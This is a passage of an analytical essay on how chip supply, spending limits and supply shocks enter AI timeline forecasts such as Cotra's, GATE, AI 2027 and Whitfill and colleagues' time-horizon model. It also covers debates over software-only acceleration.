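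In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its assumed growth in spending from 34–91% a year, a range based on the very largest training runs, because it decided that the trend across all significant runs was more reliable. A hundredfold increase in spending takes about nine and a half years at the middle of the old range and a little over four at the middle of the new one. The model could therefore assume much faster growth in compute without any change in the supply of chips.

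The Direct Approach gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI and a 90th percentile of 2084. At the middle growth rate, spending would not reach the middle of its assumed range of limits until about 2030, so the limit probably affects the late dates more than the median.

### Hardware that AI helps to design

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff (2023) tracks the growth of the world's chip stock and the share used by the largest training run, and it includes delays before better hardware comes into use. In the model, AI gradually takes over research tasks in software and hardware, which leads to better chips, more compute and more capable AI. Hardware is therefore partly a result of AI progress, whereas Cotra treats it only as an input.

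One of Davidson's hardware parameters measures how much chip design improves with more research. Davidson estimated it at 5.2, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1, from GPU data for 2006–2022. If research effort grows steadily, each doubling of effort comes with about 5.2 doublings of computing per dollar. This parameter can't represent factory capacity, because a better design doesn't help much if TSMC has no spare wafers.

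*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post about a newer model from the group behind AI 2027, reports that Davidson's model, with his preferred settings, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do almost everything people can, in 2040. It adds that compute and algorithms then both improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updating his model moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Because both inputs changed, the shift doesn't show the effect of faster compute growth alone.

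### Paying more to expand faster

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which developers can add chips faster only by paying much more for each one. A single planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, other capital and research, and divides the chips between training and running AI systems. The model has no competing laboratories, so no company can grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

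The central formula gives the yearly spending needed to add capacity at a rate x, measured as a fraction of the existing stock:

spending = V × ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a)

V is what the whole stock would cost at ordinary prices. The timescale a determines how soon costs start to rise, and the exponent χ determines how steeply they rise. When x is small, spending is roughly V × x, and chips cost their ordinary price.

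The default exponent is 4 (range 3 to 5), and the default timescale is two years (range one to four). The timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. The exponent is more of a judgement. *GATE* uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and assumes that chip supply is much harder to expand because it depends on specialised machines and materials.

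Now suppose the planner wants to double the compute stock. *GATE* assumes that 30% of the stock wears out each year, so the planner also has to replace old chips. Doubling in one year requires a continuous growth rate of 0.693, and adding 0.3 for replacements gives x = 0.993. Doubling in two years gives x = 0.647. With the default values, yearly spending as a multiple of the stock's ordinary cost is:

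- one year: ((1 + 2 × 0.993)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8 ≈ 9.8
- two years: ((1 + 2 × 0.647)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8 ≈ 3.3

The stock grows along the way, which raises spending with it. Over the whole period, if chips themselves don't improve, the totals are:

| | Doubling in one year | Doubling in two years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at ordinary prices | 1.4 × starting stock | 1.9 × starting stock |
| Cost with GATE's adjustment | 14.2 × starting stock | 9.6 × starting stock |
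| Average yearly spending | 14.2 × starting stock | 4.8 × starting stock |

Doubling in one year costs 47% more in total than doubling in two, and almost three times as much per year. At ordinary prices, the slow doubling would be more expensive because more chips wear out along the way. The 47% figure depends heavily on the parameters. It falls to 16% with an exponent of 3 and rises to 89% with an exponent of 5.

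(The paper's own description of the timescale seems to be the wrong way round. For a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2, it says that about 70% of investment is lost when spending equals the value of the stock. By the formula, about 73% of the money turns into new capacity and 27% is lost.)

These multiples look too high for chips bought at market prices, probably because the starting stock is so small relative to spending. By default, the compute available for running AI is 10²⁸ FLOP a year. At *GATE*'s price of 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, that would cost only $10 billion, while yearly spending on compute starts at $200 billion. If the 10²⁸ FLOP a year is the whole starting stock, the formula makes it grow about 2.7× a year, close to the recent growth of chip output.

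However, the paper cites estimates of 10²⁹ FLOP a year or more for the world's AI chips, then divides them by ten because developers can't use every chip for AI training. If the starting stock were 10²⁹, the same $200 billion would increase it by only about 24% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the real stock tripled in 2025. The cost formula gives believable growth from the low starting stock but would be too pessimistic if applied to all the world's chips.

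Even from the low starting stock, the planner would add only about twice as many chips if spending rose tenfold to $2 trillion a year. Better algorithms are more useful when chips are this expensive because they improve the whole existing stock, while better chip designs only help with new purchases.

*GATE* also caps computing at 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, on the assumption that computing can use at most 1% of the Earth's energy budget without harmful heating. The 20 million H100e in the world in May 2026 could perform about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year at their 16-bit peak, so this cap will not limit computing in the next few years. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, *GATE* predicts AGI in 2034 with median parameters.

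### Counting wafers, packages and memory

AI 2027's compute forecast estimates what the supply chain can produce. It projects that world compute will grow 2.25× a year as chips improve and manufacturers make more of them. Chips get 1.35× more efficient each year, based on Epoch AI's historical trend, and production grows 1.65× a year, measured by silicon area because chips differ in size.

The production figure depends on packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Suppliers planned to expand capacity for both by about 1.6× a year, but AI 2027 expected them to double it each year, as they had more than doubled it in 2024. AI 2027 then divided this growth by about 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. The resulting 1.65× a year is close to the suppliers' plans, but both adjustments are largely guesses.

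Wafers looked plentiful at the time. AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in 2023, so AI 2027 expected wafers to become the limit only after 2027. From then on, it expected chip production to grow about 1.25× a year. (TSMC reported a wafer shortage in 2026.) With efficiency still improving 1.35×, world compute would grow:

1.25 × 1.35 ≈ 1.7× a year

Growth in the leading company's compute would slow even more. AI 2027 projects that it will grow 3.4× a year until the end of 2027, partly because the largest two or three companies each increase their share of world compute to 15–20%. Once a company's share stopped rising, its compute would grow at the same rate as the world's, about 1.7× a year.

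The assumption about shares has some support up to 2027. OpenAI expected its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if this means 12 GW, OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.5× a year and its computing capacity would grow faster.

AI 2027 projects that AI will improve hardware only slightly. It expects companies to automate some chip design in 2027, raising average efficiency to 2.4 times that of an H100 instead of 2.2. It also expects the leading company to use 35% of its compute for experiments and 20% for generating training data by late 2027, so a shortage could slow research even if the company protected its largest training run.

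The newer AI Futures Model explicitly predicts how the time horizon on coding tasks will grow as effective compute increases. It uses projections of the leading company's compute, which has to supply both training runs and experiments. If experiments slow down, algorithms improve more slowly.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns that growth in compute could slow because of limits on chip production, energy and investment. Its median date for a "superhuman coder", which could write software as well as a company's best programmers, only much faster, is December 2031. The AI 2027 timelines model had put it in January 2027. The post breaks down the five-year difference:

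| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI doing AI research | 2 years |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| Including compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Other parameter updates | 1 year |

Hardware therefore accounts for at most two of the five years, and probably less, because part of the delay from slower growth is due to hiring. The forecasters also changed what the model includes, so the breakdown doesn't measure how much a chip shortage would delay AI. Whitfill and colleagues link compute and AI progress more closely, treating growth in the time horizon as proportional to growth in compute.

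The AI Futures Project seems to have lowered its compute projections further in 2026. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in the AI race, says its compute forecast follows the group's forthcoming work. In that forecast, compute growth slows from 3.4× a year historically to about 2.2× in 2026 and 1.25× by 2031, mainly because ASML can't make EUV lithography machines fast enough. The world would have about 370 GW of AI computing capacity by 2031, whereas the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast projected 435 GW by 2030.

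Those rates probably refer to power. Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts, and growth that slows steadily from 2.2× to 1.25× would roughly produce its increase from 30 GW to 370 GW. If computing per watt also grows 1.35× each year, 1.25× growth in power means about 1.7× growth in computing capacity, the same rate we got for AI 2027 after wafers become scarce.

As a check, Europe 2031 estimates how many chips the expected 700 or so EUV machines could make. If half of their capacity went to AI, they could produce 390–430 GW of chips between 2026 and 2031. The forecast of about 370 GW is below that limit, but it leaves little room for delays.

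### Trend, ceiling or cost

The models use different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable:

| Model | How hardware enters | Main values | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Price, spending and a spending cap | Price halves in 2.5 years, spending doubles in 2, cap at 1% of GDP | 2050 |
| Direct Approach | Price, spending and a spending cap | Spending grows 2.5–3.5× a year, cap at 0.0137–1.46% of world output | 2029 |
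| Davidson | Chip stock, share of it in the largest run, research on chips | Returns to hardware research of 5.2 | 2040 |
| GATE | Rising cost of fast expansion | Exponent 4, timescale 2 years, 30% depreciation | 2034 |
| AI 2027 | Growth of packaging, memory and wafers | World compute grows 2.25× a year, leading company's 3.4× | January 2027 |
| AI Futures Model | Projected compute for training and experiments | Growth slows over time | December 2031 |

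A slower trend delays every future milestone, and distant ones most, while a ceiling has no effect until developers reach it. Cotra's assumptions illustrate the difference. One of the brain comparisons gives a central estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for a training run with 2020 algorithms. If better algorithms halve that requirement every 2.5 years, a developer could afford the run in about 2044.

If the price of computing halved every five years instead of every 2.5, the date would move to about 2050. If the price trend stayed the same but the spending cap fell from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, the date would move to about 2048. The lower cap would change nothing before 2035, when spending first reaches it, but a slower fall in prices would already affect a forecast for 2030.

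Cotra's model and the Direct Approach also cap spending rather than chips. Epoch AI's 2024 estimates of the physical ceilings for 2030 could replace these caps, but those estimates cover only that year, and a timeline model must also include how the ceiling rises afterwards.

GATE's cost formula is more realistic than a fixed trend in one important way, because it lets chip supply respond to spending. If AI becomes more valuable, the planner buys more chips even at higher prices. But the formula also lets the planner buy more chips at any moment by paying enough. In 2026, TSMC refused to raise its prices that far and turned down orders from Nvidia and Broadcom. The formula therefore probably describes expansion over several years better than a shortage within a single year.

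*GATE* may also be too optimistic about investment. In the standard version, the planner knows how AI will develop over the coming decades and can start building long before the chips are needed. Real chipmakers hold back because they fear a glut. An optional version makes the planner uncertain about how much compute it takes to automate work, which should make investment more cautious.

AI 2027's approach is the easiest to check against evidence because each component has its own growth rate. If memory makers expand only 1.4× a year, a forecaster can see which number to change. The drawback is that the forecaster has to predict which component will be scarce, and AI 2027 did not predict a wafer shortage before 2028.

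### Sudden losses of supply

The Direct Approach runs thousands of simulations, each of which draws one growth rate for spending and keeps it until the limit starts to slow it down. A few simulations have very slow growth, but none includes an interruption, such as developers losing a third of their chips in one year and recovering later. The wide range of dates therefore reflects uncertainty about trends rather than the risk of such an interruption.

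GATE has no random supply losses either. It depreciates hardware at a steady 30% a year, based on how often GPUs failed in the Titan supercomputer, and its optional uncertainty is about what AI can do with a given amount of compute. AI 2027 gives a single path for chip production. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different parameters, but the hardware problems the post describes are gradual limits on growth.

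Epoch AI points out that Cotra's model leaves out external events that could hold back development. Cotra acknowledged part of this problem, arguing that the model makes early dates look too likely because it does not account for unforeseen bottlenecks such as regulation, but left readers to judge how to correct for it.

Some forecasts are explicitly conditional on trends continuing. Epoch AI says the Direct Approach shows what will probably happen if compute and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, and that its results aren't the researchers' overall view. AI 2027 says that its production forecast is largely independent of the wider scenario, but that its figures for how companies use compute depend on the scenario's very fast AI progress. Both statements limit what the forecasts claim, though neither mentions a war or an earthquake.

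The modellers mostly give general reasons for keeping their models simple and don't specifically explain why they left out shocks. Epoch AI designed the Direct Approach to extrapolate historical data, and the few years of data on AI training don't include a war over Taiwan. *GATE* optimises five decisions a year over about 160 years, and random shocks would make that much harder. The AI Futures Project says it modelled the factors it considered most important and that many of its parameters are intuitive guesses. In its later report on 2030, Epoch AI argued that changes in how society treats AI development, such as a loss of investor confidence, were the most credible reasons for trends to break.

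Cotra could reasonably leave out shocks. The central estimates for different biological comparisons range from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. Covering that range would take almost 50 years at 1.9× growth a year, so losing a year or two of chip production would hardly change the forecast. The omission matters more in the AI Futures Model because its central dates were only about five years away, and a two-year interruption would be a large share of that time.

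Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped build the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, adjust its results by hand. Lifland moved the median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo added one year to his median. Lifland's allowance for unknown problems could include a chip supply shock, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for one. Adding a further delay for a crisis in Taiwan may therefore count some of the risk twice.

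## How far do forecast dates move when compute growth slows?

A slowdown in compute growth delays AI milestones much more if it also slows the search for better algorithms. In the earlier example, cutting growth in training compute from 5× to 2.5× a year delayed a thousandfold gain in effective compute by less than a year, because algorithms kept improving at the same rate. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, the delay is two years.

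Whitfill and colleagues use a model to argue that growth in the time horizon would slow in proportion to compute growth, so halving one would halve the other. Halving is logarithmic here, so compute that had grown 4× a year would grow 2× a year and take twice as long to double. The result fails if AI systems can keep improving algorithms without more chips, and researchers disagree about whether they can.

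### Why algorithms would slow down too

The horizon data come from METR, a nonprofit that gives AI models software tasks and records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Whitfill and colleagues start from two trends between 2019 and 2025, in which the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate.

If a 1% rise in effective compute (training compute C times the algorithmic multiplier A) raises the time horizon Y by γ%, then:

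growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Laboratories improve A by running experiments. For this, the model borrows a standard equation from the economics of research:

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments. λ measures how much extra progress comes from more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A depends on E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means:

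growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If experimental compute grows more slowly, laboratories can't add experiments as fast as new ideas get harder to find, so algorithmic progress slows until the two rates are back in balance. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment takes only months, or slightly longer during a slowdown.

If a laboratory always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same way, C and E both grow as fast as the total:

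growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Because the horizon and compute both grew steadily in the past, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant. If γ stays constant, the horizon will keep growing in proportion to compute.

These numbers are plausible. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, and Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), estimate λ ÷ β at about 0.95 for OpenAI. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon's exponential growth rate is 0.89 times that of compute. If compute grows 4× a year, the horizon grows 3.4× a year and doubles every 6.8 months, close to METR's figure of seven months.

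With λ ÷ β at 0.95, the equation implies that experimental compute contributes almost as much to horizon growth as training compute does. If a laboratory held experimental compute flat to protect final training runs that kept growing 4× a year, it would eventually lose about half its horizon growth, the same as if both had slowed to 2× a year. It would need fewer new chips than in the 2× case for a year or two, though, because final runs use only around a tenth of research compute.

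Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a larger difference, because their number could grow much faster.

### How well the model fits

Whitfill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to test whether γ is constant. If it is, horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line with the same slope in both families.

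The horizons for Qwen were inferred from benchmark scores, while those for Llama were measured on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The 30 data points cover about four orders of magnitude in compute, and a fit with a single slope gave an R² of 0.906.

The line may have flattened at the top because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same data, which suits some sizes better than others. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the least that could have reached the same training loss, and the R² rose to 0.949. A curve that bends downwards fits slightly better, at 0.972, so the returns to compute may be shrinking.

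The test holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when experiments grow more slowly. The assumption that they do accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown, and it is based mainly on economic theory and the steadiness of both trends.

### From OpenAI's budget to a date

To estimate dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute would grow at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

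As a result, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it has further to grow, and more of that growth happens after the slowdown begins.

Nearer milestones move less. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability arrives two years late in the main projection, but seven years late if returns to compute are shrinking, as in the curved fit. The choice between these two curves, which both fit the data well, therefore matters more than most details of OpenAI's budget. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

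Since then, horizons have grown faster. Take a model with a 16-hour horizon, about where METR's measurements stood in spring 2026, and suppose the horizon doubles every four months. A work month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings ≈ 14 months

If compute growth halves and the horizon follows, each doubling takes eight months and the total is 27 months. The table also shows a slowdown that starts a year later:

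| Horizon | No slowdown | Growth halves now | Growth halves after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | 14 months | 27 months | 15 months |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | 28 months | 56 months | 44 months |

On the faster trend, a one-month horizon would arrive around the middle of 2027. A slowdown that began in 2028, as in OpenAI's projections, would come too late to delay it, whereas the original projection showed a four-year delay. The slowdown could still delay a one-year horizon by many months.

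### Lead times that get longer

The spending projections may also be too fast. In September 2025, Epoch AI published *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, in which Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Their estimates are:

| Compute investment | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 years |
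| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 years |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by about 4.5 years between $30 million and $300 billion, or a little over a year for each tenfold increase.

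Long lead times slow growth because investors want to see results before they commit more money. A thousandfold expansion could be an extremely expensive mistake, so Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, then wait for the new models to earn revenue before deciding on the next increase. They therefore think it is unrealistic to invest $25 trillion in AI straight away, as *GATE* recommends.

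In one example, OpenAI has about $15 billion worth of compute, and the total grows 2.2× a year. At that rate, it reaches $1 trillion in about 5.3 years, around 2030. Longer lead times delay this to around 2035.

It isn't obvious where the five years come from. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.8 tenfold increases, so if the extra lead time counted once, the delay would be 1.8 years. To get five, the delays have to accumulate. Each 2.2× step adds 0.34 years to the lead time. If every step has to wait for the one before it, the first takes about 0.34 years longer than normal, the second 0.68 years longer, and so on. Over 5.3 steps, the total is roughly:

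½ × 0.34 × 5.3² ≈ 4.8 years

Edelman and Ho don't give this formula, but it reproduces their result. They are inconsistent about the main input. Their headline estimate is that lead times grow by a year per tenfold increase, but they also write that the growth might be only "4 months instead of 8 months". By the same formula, eight months would delay the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2033, and four months to about 2032.

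Near the end of this path, spending takes almost three years to grow 2.2×, or only about 1.3× a year. If computing per dollar keeps improving 1.35× a year, OpenAI's compute then grows about 1.8× a year, down from 3×. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon would grow a little over half as fast as at the start.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed so far. The company planned to triple its compute budget in 2026, well above the 2.2× a year that Edelman and Ho began with. This is only weak evidence against them, because their argument predicts a delay of less than half a year over such a small increase, and higher rental prices account for some of the spending. Edelman and Ho expected training runs to be affected later still, because laboratories could keep increasing training compute 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips.

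The bigger problem is the assumption that each investment starts only after the previous one is finished. Anthropic has signed contracts worth roughly $800 billion, most of them for capacity that suppliers have yet to deliver, and TSMC is developing nearly 20 factories and packaging plants at once. If projects overlap like this, the extra lead times mostly overlap too, and the delay is closer to two years than five. Builders can also move faster when they have to. xAI finished the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, while a project that size normally takes one to two years.

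### Did compute cause the recent acceleration?

According to METR (2026), the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The four-month doubling time in the example above lies between the two.

Growth in chip output, by contrast, slowed to about 2.5× a year after 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If horizons can accelerate without faster growth in compute, a constant ratio between the two is a less reliable guide to the future. How much less reliable depends on what caused the acceleration.

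Developers may have got a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks whose answers a program can check. They used little compute for this at first and then scaled it up quickly. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that this compute may soon match the amount used for ordinary pre-training. The long-term trend would then resume its old pace, all forecast dates would move earlier by less than a year, and the model of Whitfill and colleagues would still work.

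The way METR measures the horizon may also account for some of the acceleration. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

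According to METR, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached one hour in February 2025. Some of the rapid growth in those two years probably came from models passing through the range of task lengths where gains are easier. The best models are now past that range, so it can't explain the growth since then.

AI may also have started to speed up its own development. METR spent August to October 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3× to 3× (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate was very uncertain.

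If this is right, a chip shortage would slow Anthropic less than the proportional model predicts. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI assistance supplies 80% of the extra 0.9. If compute growth halves, and all progress except the part from AI assistance halves with it, overall progress slows by about 31% instead of 50%. The one-month horizon in the earlier example would take about 20 months to reach instead of 27. This estimate is probably too optimistic, since AI assistants need chips to run.

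METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

The acceleration also may not extend to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's benchmark. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D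 as increasingly hard to measure.

### Can AI researchers replace missing chips?

Software-only acceleration means AI speeding up its own algorithmic research without more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that only experimental compute improves algorithms, which rules this out. If it happened, progress could continue at its old rate or faster even if chip supply stopped growing.

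Sceptics reply that machine learning is an experimental science. A million AI researchers could propose a huge number of ideas but would have to test them on the same chips. Once they had made every experiment as efficient as possible, progress would slow again, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, examines this objection with a formula that economists use for production:

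pace of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is research compute and L is research labour, human or AI, both set to 1 at today's level. The parameter ρ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When ρ is negative, extra labour helps less and less, and the pace of research cannot exceed K × 2^(−1/ρ).

Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, unlimited AI labour with today's compute would make progress only about 6 times as fast as today. This ceiling depends heavily on ρ. It is 2 times today's pace at a ρ of −1, 32 times at −0.2 and about 1,000 times at −0.1.

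Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Economists usually estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. Factory data also show the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming smarter or thinking faster. And if an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can test models of a given ability twice as often on the same chips.

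Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of experiments the world could run at close to the size of the largest training runs fell over the past decade, apparently without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence that near-frontier experiments were not the limit in the past, which weakens the objection that only experiments of that size are informative. Davidson also believes a ceiling below 10 times today's pace is implausible, but the support for this is weaker because it comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

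A chip shortage would still matter if Davidson is right. In the formula, the ceiling on the pace is proportional to compute, so halving a laboratory's chips would halve the ceiling. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, halving compute would cut the pace by about 30%.

### What the data can show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024, so if the two are good substitutes, the laboratories should have used much more compute per researcher.

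They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour and compute replace each other easily and below 1 if research needs both. They got 2.58 when they measured compute as the total used for research, and −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they measured it as the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Software-only acceleration is plausible under the first estimate, but under the second, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

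The data are too weak to settle the disagreement. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Later estimates suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final runs that year. A constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

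Even if researchers need few experiments, they may need large training runs to benefit from what they discover. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, discusses a comparison between the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of the apparent progress from new algorithms may therefore come from a few older ones that help more as training runs get larger.

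In that case, a chip shortage would slow measured algorithmic progress directly. Ho is cautious about the evidence because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the researchers extrapolated the results to 10²³. He also thinks that much recent progress came from better training data, which may depend less on scale. And laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year. During a long shortage, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well at smaller scale.

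Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also treats the dependence on scale as a crux. But the two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Ho gives about a 15% chance of a similar event. Davidson and Houlden consider a smaller acceleration in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They give about a 60% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software alone will produce more than three years of progress in less than one year.

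### How strong is the feedback now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out the conditions under which AI progress would keep accelerating even if compute and human labour stopped growing. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

Better AI raises research effort, more effort improves algorithms, and better algorithms raise AI capability. Progress accelerates on its own if an extra ECI point leads to more than one further point:

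return to research × extra research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

ECI rises by 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The return to research is calculated as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are assumed to be about 3× a year, so the ratio is 1. Each ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

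The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues assume no gain at the start. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The true figure is probably below that, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and research also depends on compute.

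Still, the gap could close quickly. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the most recent points may be worth more than the earlier ones. The threshold is uncertain too. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year instead of 3×. At that rate, with research effort still growing 3×, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But Ho suspects that much of that efficiency came from larger training runs. If so, more research effort couldn't reproduce it without more chips, and the lower threshold would be misleading.

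AI systems working as researchers also use chips that could run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. A lab short of chips would have to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of their experiments.

An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in all areas. In that case, a chip shortage could delay AI that does most office jobs while coding and algorithm research continued to speed up.

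Laboratories could settle much of this by randomly giving some research teams more staff and others more compute, then comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues say such an experiment would be expensive, and suggest first asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

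## What would a sudden cut in chip output do to frontier training compute?

A six-month halt in AI chip production would leave training compute only about a month behind schedule two years later, provided that chipmakers kept adding capacity during the halt. A year in which output stayed flat instead of growing would set training compute back more, eventually by a full year. A war over Taiwan could both halt production and stall its growth, but almost no published forecast of AI timelines allows for one.

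### Lost months and lost growth

If chip output grows 2.5× a year, as it has since 2024, and owners retire no chips, the compute stock also grows 2.5× a year. A stock of 1 when the shock begins would reach 2.5^t after t years without the shock.

Imagine that factories stop for six months and then return to the output they would have reached anyway. The missing chips amount to 2.5^0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.58 of the starting stock, and that number never gets any bigger. Once the halt is over:

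stock ÷ trend = 1 − 0.58 ÷ 2.5^t

Now imagine that factories keep running, but output stays flat for a year. They add ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 of the starting stock in that year, where normal growth would have added 1.5. Output then grows 2.5× a year again, but from the lower level. Once the flat year is over:

stock ÷ trend = 0.4 + 0.92 ÷ 2.5^t

The delay is the time the stock would normally take to grow by the missing amount:

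delay in years = log(trend ÷ stock) ÷ log(2.5)

| Time since the shock began | Six-month halt: stock as share of trend | Delay | Flat year: stock as share of trend | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 63% | 6 months | 92% | 1.1 months |
| 1 year | 77% | 3.5 months | 77% | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 91% | 1.3 months | 55% | 7.9 months |
| 3 years | 96% | 0.5 months | 46% | 10.2 months |
| 5 years | 99% | 0.1 months | 41% | 11.7 months |

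After one year, the halt and the flat year have reduced the number of chips made by almost exactly the same amount. The flat year matters much more after that, because the lost growth leaves annual output at only 40% of what it would have been, every year from then on. The chips missed during the halt soon hardly matter, because factories produce so many each year once they restart.

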